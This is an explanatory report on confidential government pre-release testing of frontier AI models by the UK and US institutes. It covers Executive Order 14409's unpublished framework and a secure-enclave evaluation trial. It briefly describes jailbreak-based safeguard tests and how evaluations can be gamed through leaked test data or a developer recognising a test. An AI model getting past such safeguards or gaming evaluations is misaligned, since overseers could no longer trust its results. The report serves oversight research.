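# Confidential government testing of frontier AI models before release, and whether it can replace public scrutiny

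## How governments test AI models before release

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Developers test their own models, but since late 2023 several of the largest developers have also let government testers use models before release. The testers look for abilities that could endanger national security or public safety, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time.

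The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lead government testing of AI models before release. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both depend on developers to take part voluntarily, and developers and testers agree to keep much of what they share confidential.

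### Why a government wants to see a model early

British ministers cited their own surprise at the release of the chatbot ChatGPT to explain why they created the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper presented to Parliament, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission, according to the government's short overview *AI Safety Institute*, was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI.

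A test after release may find a danger that thousands of people can already exploit. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organisations that were using it to find and patch flaws in their software. A government that knows of such a model before general release has some time to protect its own systems too.

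*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its methods about a year into its work, gives further reasons for governments to test models. Government testers can check a company's claims about its product without the company's conflict of interest. They may find weaknesses that the developer missed. They can also draw on sensitive knowledge of hostile groups and their methods, which a company is unlikely to have. American officials also want to use testing to learn how US models compare with those of other countries.

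Some of these purposes require more openness than others. Security officials can act on a private warning, but a check on a company's claims is of little use to the public unless the public learns the result.

### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2026

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the testing statement. That statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), provided for tests before and after deployment, and for governments to share the outcomes with other countries where they could do so safely. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving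 companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. The statement mostly lists what governments "plan" to do, and it contains no penalty for a company that withdraws. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts a separate voluntary commitment, made before the summit, in which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised AISI access to their latest models before release.

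The British government launched AISI at the summit and had to build it quickly. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Hogarth (2024) had announced in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing was under way. *Our 2025 year in review*, written by AISI's director at the end of 2025, says the institute had tested more than 30 models, but does not separate tests before release from tests after it (Beaumont, 2025).

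The United States followed with written agreements on 29 August 2024, when its AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release, and it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

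Both institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI in June 2025, and observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development. But CAISI kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

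On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, which brought the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased at the time.

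The American body has since taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was in use by late October 2026, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The new name reflects the federal government's switch to "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Most public documents about the center's testing still use the name CAISI.

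The UK AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. CAISI receives $10 million, about an eighth as much, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One left within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings, while others think it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

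British access to American models also depended on the US government. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and then reversed the request. The Straits Times published the Reuters account as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### The course of a test

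Testing begins with an agreement, which neither country's testing body has the power to make a developer sign. The American memorandum of 2024 created a framework for access to each company's major new models, so a single agreement can cover many tests. The public learns that an agreement exists when the government or the company announces it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for models to test that are likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It judges this partly from the computing power used in training, since capability tends to rise with it. AISI concedes that this method could miss other risky systems. Whatever AISI chooses, the developer decides what to hand over and when.

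The developer also decides which version the testers receive. Released models have safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. AISI asks for both the version intended for the public and a copy with its safeguards weakened or absent. If the public version refuses to help with a nerve agent, the testers learn something about the refusal, but not what the model could explain to someone who got past it. NIST says developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so some tests may take place without such a copy.

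AISI also negotiates the form of access with developers. It wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. It asks for regular conversations with the company staff who know the model best, and for the results of the company's own tests. It also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log what testers type, since a developer that kept the test questions could prepare later models for them. The access window is the period in which testers can use a model before its release.

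Few people know that a given test is taking place. AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gives access only to those who need it. It uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment exercise. In the United States, those who know can include evaluators from across government, who may join a test and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group that CAISI convenes. The taskforce draws on the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among other agencies.

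The testers choose the tests, and at AISI they do most of the design before the model arrives. They write down the tasks, the scoring rules and even a draft of the report, with the kinds of headline claim that they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers can then criticise the plan while there is still time. The work covers four main areas:

- For cyber abilities, AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target computer system and find a hidden item. Scores vary a good deal between different kinds of cyber task, so a poor result on one gives little comfort about the others.
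- Chemical and biological tests include open-ended questions. Another language model grades the answers against marking schemes written by experts, and the testers calibrate those grades against human ones. In a slower kind of study, researchers compare how well people do on a harmless stand-in task with AI and with ordinary tools such as internet search.
- Tests of autonomy put the model inside software that supplies tools and handles errors, then set it a long task with many steps. The aim is to see how far it can get without a person directing it.
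- In safeguard tests, specialists try to make the public version comply with requests that it should refuse. A prompt or technique that succeeds is a jailbreak.

AISI has also tested for effects on society, such as a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs. CAISI's stated focus is narrower. Its current NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" to examine.

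The depth of testing depends on the early results. In the scheme that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was piloting, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result leads to another week or two of manual work. A large jump in capability calls for lengthy probing by experts, and perhaps studies with human participants, which can take several more weeks. AISI called this scheme its "ideal end state", and said it had "a long way to go" in drawing out everything a model can do. A reassuring result therefore means that the testers did not get the model to do something dangerous with the methods and time they had, though a better-resourced attacker might.

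The testing body shares its findings with the developer first. AISI aims to report before release so that the company can, for example, block an attack that broke its safeguards. In 2025 its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Beaumont. AISI leaves some details of its method out of the report to prevent manipulation, according to techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies. The developer may not hear every result either, because AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that bore on national security. Officials elsewhere in government may also learn of the results.

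The developer then decides whether to release the model. AISI is not a regulator, and techUK reported that AISI saw its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight" and did not label models "safe" or "unsafe". AISI considered the science too young for certification. CAISI's agreements likewise refer to "voluntary product improvements". Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, led to another voluntary testing framework, which the White House finalised in August but did not publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

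Results are published last, if at all. The developer usually releases a model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests and may mention the government's work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes selected results and leaves out proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. Government testers occasionally publish a separate report, as AISI and its American counterpart did after jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

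### Which terms are public

The US government has announced its agreements in press releases of about a page each. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that in May 2026 the government did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it expected to impose in response to test results. The 2024 and 2026 announcements outline the agreements but leave out most of the terms that would settle a dispute.

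| Subject | In the announcements | Absent from them |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI (2024) | How anyone decides that a model is major |
| Timing | Access before and after release | The length of the access window |
| Version | Frequently one with reduced or no safeguards | Whether CAISI can insist on it |
| Testers | Evaluators from across government, with classified testing possible | Which agencies see the results of a given test |
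| Findings | Feedback to developers and voluntary improvements | What a developer must do about a serious danger |
| Publication | No terms | Who may publish, and whether the developer can object |

More is publicly known about how the United Kingdom tests models than about the access it gets from developers. AISI has described the kinds of test it runs and released Inspect, the software it runs them on, for free. It has also listed the access that good testing requires, but not which developers have granted which kinds. Beaumont wrote that the British government's wider memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with AISI. Such commitments can cover anything from a brief trial to months of close collaboration.

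CAISI still publishes some material. In late November 2026, it asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance helps outsiders judge whether a method is sound in general, but it doesn't show them how a particular model performed in testing.

### Confidential and classified

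Information from these tests can be confidential or classified. Confidential information is private by agreement between a developer and a tester, who can also agree to release it. Government secrecy rules restrict classified information to people with clearance, and a company cannot waive those rules, even for facts about its own product.

A single model may undergo both unclassified and classified tests. NIST tasks CAISI with leading unclassified evaluations, but their results can still stay confidential indefinitely. The May 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified settings. A developer may want confidentiality to protect a trade secret or a launch date, and a tester may want it to keep test questions from circulating. Classification is supposed to prevent harm to national security. When a government publishes nothing about a test, outsiders generally cannot tell which of these reasons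 applies.

### What counts as public scrutiny

Public scrutiny is examination by people outside the developer and the testing body, who can see the evidence, challenge it and demand an answer. In American car safety, for example, government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the data, share them with the public and prescribe national standards, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for something similar in AI, with "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

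Readers must be able to see the evidence. They would need to know which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it, what they tried and what happened. An announcement that AISI or CAISI tested a model is not enough.

Outsiders need more than a published score to check a test result. Anyone can download Inspect, but researchers cannot repeat a test without the questions and the model version that AISI used. Some of this material would be dangerous to publish, so assessors, testers or auditors who are independent of both the developer and the government may have to do the checking.

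It should be clear which official or executive is responsible for a judgement, and that person should have a duty to explain it to a legislature, a court or the public. A spokesperson who can decline to comment does not fill this role. In November 2026, the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the American centre and received a general statement about US leadership.

After a bad finding, the developer might have to repair the model, delay it or keep it off the market, and would not make that choice alone. A finding can also have an effect without being made public. If AISI privately shows a company a jailbreak and the company fixes it before launch, users are safer, even though no outsider has seen the evidence, checked it or questioned anyone about it.

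## The US executive order of June 2026 and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the US government another way to see models early, separate from CAISI's agreements with individual developers. The order instructs federal agencies and did not need a vote in Congress. Most of it concerns the defence of government and private computer networks, and Section 3 deals with frontier models.

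The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start. Hospitals, banks and utilities would use a powerful new model to find and fix their own security weaknesses before hostile hackers could get access to the model. Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, the government would have access to such a model before the defenders and help choose which organisations received it.

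### Section 3, clause by clause

The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. The Defense Department acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Homeland Security acts through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The departments had to consult NIST, among others, but section 3 does not mention CAISI.

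**Clause (a)** requires a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models' scores. The officials must also choose a threshold, and a model that exceeds it is a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. It is unclear whether this means choosing the threshold or deciding that a particular model has exceeded it. The Federation of American Scientists believes the director does both, while IAPS, an AI policy think tank, believes the agencies set the threshold and the director applies it. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

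The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements for early access to it.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They could also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", the organisations that receive the model early, and work with officials to select those partners.

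The 30-day period is a maximum, down from 90 days in a draft that Trump nearly signed in May. It ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order does not specify which tests they would run in that time, or whether they would have to tell the developer what they found.

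Government access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. Developers have good reason to want such terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a government store of sensitive model details could become a target. But the order leaves the wording to the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether an official who found a serious danger could warn Congress, or whether a developer could publish the official's findings.

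Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. Under this order, a developer can therefore release a covered model without showing it to the government. Officials have other powers, however, and in June they used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

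Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that only half of the scheme is voluntary. In a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quoted, he wrote that the NSA applies the label through a benchmark "you can't see or contest", and that companies choose only whether to hand over access. His description is fair for models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could. For an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's help, and clause (b) makes asking for a ruling voluntary.

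The label creates no legal duty. But Mondaq's legal note *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. A developer that disagrees with the NSA also has little recourse, since section 5 of the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

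### How the White House completed and withheld the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day, White House staff went through the document with companies in private. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms were among those present. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, some industry participants felt they had received little guidance on how the process would work, while others said this was because the framework would change with the technology. Companies that were not invited learned nothing about the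 framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether an allied government could be one.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Mitchell's sources said officials were considering whether to include them later. Open-weight models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, so the exemption may have excluded few dangerous models in August. It would matter more if an open-weight model passed the threshold, because its developer could not recall copies already downloaded.

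Officials gave few reasons for keeping the document private. The one who spoke to Axios said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require publication, but this statement doesn't explain what harm publication would do. Mitchell reported that officials also cited national security and said the document was still evolving. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document.

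Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework had. By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages, with almost all of the text blacked out. The pages revealed little except that two senior technology officials were involved, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

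The government and Protect Democracy then reached an agreement, but on 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had to list what it was withholding, and *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, summarised the list.

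| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

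The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. That is hard to reconcile with the official's argument in August that the framework could be withheld because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may repeat parts of the classified benchmark. The government has not said publicly whether either explanation is correct.

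The dates on the list show that officials began the work before the rules were ready. They were writing to developers about trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The list describes the partners as cleared for early access to "a covered model", so the government was treating at least one model as covered by September at the latest, though it has not named any. The only record the government identified on legal authority was the draft order from May.

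No court had ruled on these grounds by early November. In early December the White House had still not published the framework.

### What justifies each kind of secrecy

The government is keeping the benchmark, the threshold and the rules of the process secret, and a reason for withholding one may not justify withholding the others. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

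The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Leaked tasks would be of little use as a test, and realistic hacking tasks might also reveal what the NSA knows about weak points in particular systems or about the methods of foreign hackers. But officials could protect the tasks and still publish the kinds of skill the benchmark covers, the tools a model may use and the number of attempts it gets, all of which can change a score considerably. AISI publishes such details about its own tests, whereas the order classifies the whole process.

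Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend. Withholding the exact score from the public does little to stop developers from training models to finish just below it, because only developers could do this and the order allows officials to share their assessments with them. A better argument for secrecy is that a published threshold would show foreign governments what level of skill alarms American officials, and perhaps hint at what American hackers can already do. Even so, officials could describe the level in general terms, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

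A secret threshold also has drawbacks. Developers want to know early whether a model is likely to be covered, because coverage affects their release plans. Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer in the Bush White House, told Mitchell that nobody understood well what would put a model "in the penalty box". The Congressional Research Service points out that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. If the NSA had set the threshold so high that it missed a dangerous model, the public would have no way to notice.

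The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules of the process. A document can be public while it is still changing, and agencies often publish drafts and dated revisions, as CAISI does with its measurement guidance. National security is a better reason for withholding some passages than for withholding all seven pages. Details of how officials guard a model could help someone steal it. A list of trusted partners would show hackers which companies to break into to get a covered model, and the government also says it drew the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

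None of this applies to the length of government access, the procedure for disputing a decision, or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish those criteria and base them on what an organisation does. A utility or hospital could then see whether it qualified, without anyone having to reveal which ones had the model.

Secrecy is also a problem for a voluntary scheme, because a company can't make an informed decision to join a process whose terms it hasn't read. The three developers that commented on the draft knew the terms before the companies at the August meeting did, and rivals that weren't invited still don't know them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quoted, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

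### One agency in two roles

The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly that, under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, or the threshold is in the wrong place, no qualified outsider can catch the mistake. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects more broadly to leaving these judgements to an intelligence agency. It argues that when approving medicines and regulating vehicle safety, the government publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

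The NSA also has an interest in using the models. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it may want to use a model that it judges dangerous. A company with a similar interest would face questions about it, though the interest does not show that the NSA would judge badly.

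The best reply to concerns about the NSA's power starts with the text of the order. The NSA shares the task of building the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and its director must consult several other officials before making a determination. If IAPS reads clause (a) correctly, the agencies set the threshold jointly and the director only applies it. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, complained that power was too divided, calling the arrangement a "three-headed hydra". The NSA's decision also matters less than it would in a licensing system, because clause (c) lets developers release a model whatever the NSA decides. Few other bodies have as many people with both security clearance and advanced hacking experience as the NSA.

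This reply is partly persuasive, especially on expertise. But consultation is a weaker check than it looks, because everyone the director must consult works for the same president. They might correct a technical error but are unlikely to expose one that embarrasses the administration. The point about low stakes also holds only while developers feel free to refuse. Even then, the public would have little protection if the NSA wrongly cleared a model, because nobody outside the process would learn that the agency had looked at it. Nor is CAISI filling that gap. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials told it to pause public reports on its own model reviews while agencies implemented the order.

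The Federation of American Scientists proposes that separate research centres assess the evaluation standards and that government agencies make the final decision. It suggests centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Those contracts also limit the centres' independence, because they would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department that pays them.

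## The case for testing in confidence

Supporters of confidential testing argue that governments learn more about dangerous models, and learn it earlier, when developers and officials can trust each other with secrets. They can argue this without defending the White House's decision to withhold its framework. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which a private report can serve: helping governments understand the risks of AI, and helping developers make their systems more secure.

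Five arguments support the claim. They rest on different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Results that could help an attacker

A report on a model's dangerous abilities can also show people how to misuse them. If testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin, anyone who reads the prompt can use it until the developer fixes the fault. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that descriptions of safeguards carry a similar risk, because they can help people get around them. This argument for confidentiality holds only if the report contains something that attackers don't already know and could use before anyone removes the danger.

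The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns of "information and attention hazards" in its guidance, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Published facts may help someone cause harm, and publicity may draw people to a misuse they had not considered. Even so, for a biological test, the forum would normally publish which models were tested, the general methods, the main findings and the limitations. It would share detailed methods and threat scenarios only with trusted networks, which include government agencies, and specific vulnerabilities and private question sets only with those who need them.

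The forum also allows for testers to share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The argument that publishing results could enable misuse is weakest when testers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and some experts want more openness in those cases so that outsiders can check the conclusion.

Anthropic and OpenAI relied on this argument in December 2026. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

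The companies ran these tests themselves, but a government tester with the same findings would face the same choice about what to publish. Attackers could use a published method before banks and websites had replaced the vulnerable systems, which is a good reason to withhold it. Publishing the dates might hint at how quickly a model can find such a flaw, but outsiders need them to check the companies' assurance that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

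Security officials presented the episode as a success for private cooperation. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay also reported that mixed messages over the previous week had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat.

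### Trade secrets and unreleased models

Testers want access to some of a developer's most valuable property, and under a voluntary scheme the developer can refuse. Bucknall and colleagues say developers have to protect both a model's trained weights and the details of its design. A leading model's weights already cost tens of millions of dollars to produce in early 2025. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned of an improvement could save a great deal of money.

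Theft of a reduced-safeguard version would also be a safety problem, because the thief would have a model that refused very little. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that its own work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones it receives. It has specialists regularly attack its computer systems to find weak points, and it applies the government's security rules for commercially sensitive information. NIST also cites the need to "safeguard intellectual property" in describing its work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, on ways to test AI without exposing either side's data.

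Developers do share models with reduced safeguards under the current agreements, as the argument predicts, but this doesn't show what they would do under more open terms. Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee access, because developers may insist on it and still have other reasons to refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

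Some of the information that companies call trade secrets deserves less protection than the rest. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims. A tester who promises to keep everything confidential protects that interest along with the legitimate ones.

### Classified knowledge of weapons and cyber threats

Governments can use their secret knowledge of weapons and hostile hackers to design tests. The UK AI Security Institute tries to base its tests on risk models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to real harm. It says detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about how the harm could happen and who might cause it.

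If officials know that a hostile group keeps failing at one stage of making a pathogen, the most informative test would be to ask the model about that stage. Publishing the question would show other groups which stage is difficult and warn the first group that it was being watched.

Research on other industries gives this argument some support. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, telecoms and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and severe, and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, they helped to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies assessed only the auditors. The paper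 recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings.

The study describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether the audits worked. It supports a claim about who should handle sensitive evidence but leaves open what the public should learn, because an official can examine secret evidence and still publish a judgement. Much testing does not need classified knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest keeping tests private where they depend on national security information and opening up those in less sensitive fields.

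### Frank conversations with developers

The UK AI Security Institute wants to discuss existing and planned safeguards with a company's engineers, along with the techniques that best bring out a model's abilities. Supporters of confidentiality assume that engineers would be more guarded if a rival, a journalist or a lawyer might later read what they said.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes frequent technical discussions with the two governments' testers, and daily contact during critical phases. The company credits this sustained work with helping outside teams find more complex vulnerabilities than a single test would. This is good evidence for close contact but weaker evidence for secrecy, because it doesn't show how the company's engineers would have behaved if the testers had planned to publish a summary.

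Frankness can also conflict with a tester's need to keep its methods secret. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff on an early test of one of the company's models by the evaluator METR, then called ARC. After reading the final report, the staff thought they could have helped ARC find more if they had known more about its "clever and well-designed" approach. But a developer that knows how a test works can prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues propose that developers tell testers more without learning the testers' methods. Testers might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew, but the researchers think this could be acceptable in exchange for independence.

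### Questions the model has not seen

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare AI testing to a school exam, where a perfect score means little if the student has seen the questions. If a test question appears in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the model may give the right answer without having the ability the question was supposed to measure.

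Test questions can leak into training data by accident. When testers use a model on the developer's computers, the developer receives their questions in readable form, and a stored copy may end up in the training data for a later model. The no-logging guarantees that AISI seeks are meant to prevent this, but testers have had no good way to check that developers honor them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. It also cites later work showing that leaked test data raises scores more in larger models.

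A developer could also cheat deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen installed software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and cut emissions properly only during those tests. An AI developer could cheat without such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system being tested.

This comparison also shows that the argument supports hiding only the questions, and sometimes the scoring method, from the developer. Publishing the questions would defeat the purpose, since developers collect training data from the internet. But the developer already knows that the test exists, which model is involved and how long the testers have it, so hiding those facts from the public does not prevent contamination.

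### The secure-enclave trial

Testers need to protect their questions, and developers need to protect their models. These needs conflict if the testers have to send their questions to the developer's computers or the developer has to send its model to theirs. In 2024 OpenMined worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic on a trial that avoided both. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial in detail.

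AISI's side kept its test questions from Anthropic, and Anthropic kept its model's weights from AISI. Both sides used harmless stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The secrecy was incomplete even in principle, because Anthropic could read the code that put the questions to the model, and the researcher running the test could see the model's architecture.

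The two sides sent their confidential material to a secure enclave, a protected area of computer hardware. The enclave encrypts the data in its memory with a temporary key that the computer's owner cannot read. The chip uses a secret number, set at the factory, to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything confidential, each side can compare this fingerprint with that of the software it approved. This check is called attestation.

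The trial went through five steps:

1. Each side supplied a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real model or questions.
2. Both sides read the code and approved it, along with rules on who would receive the results.
3. They checked the enclave through attestation services run by Nvidia and Microsoft.
4. The model and the questions travelled over encrypted connections into the enclave, which ran the test.
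5. The researcher who had started the test received the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what remained.

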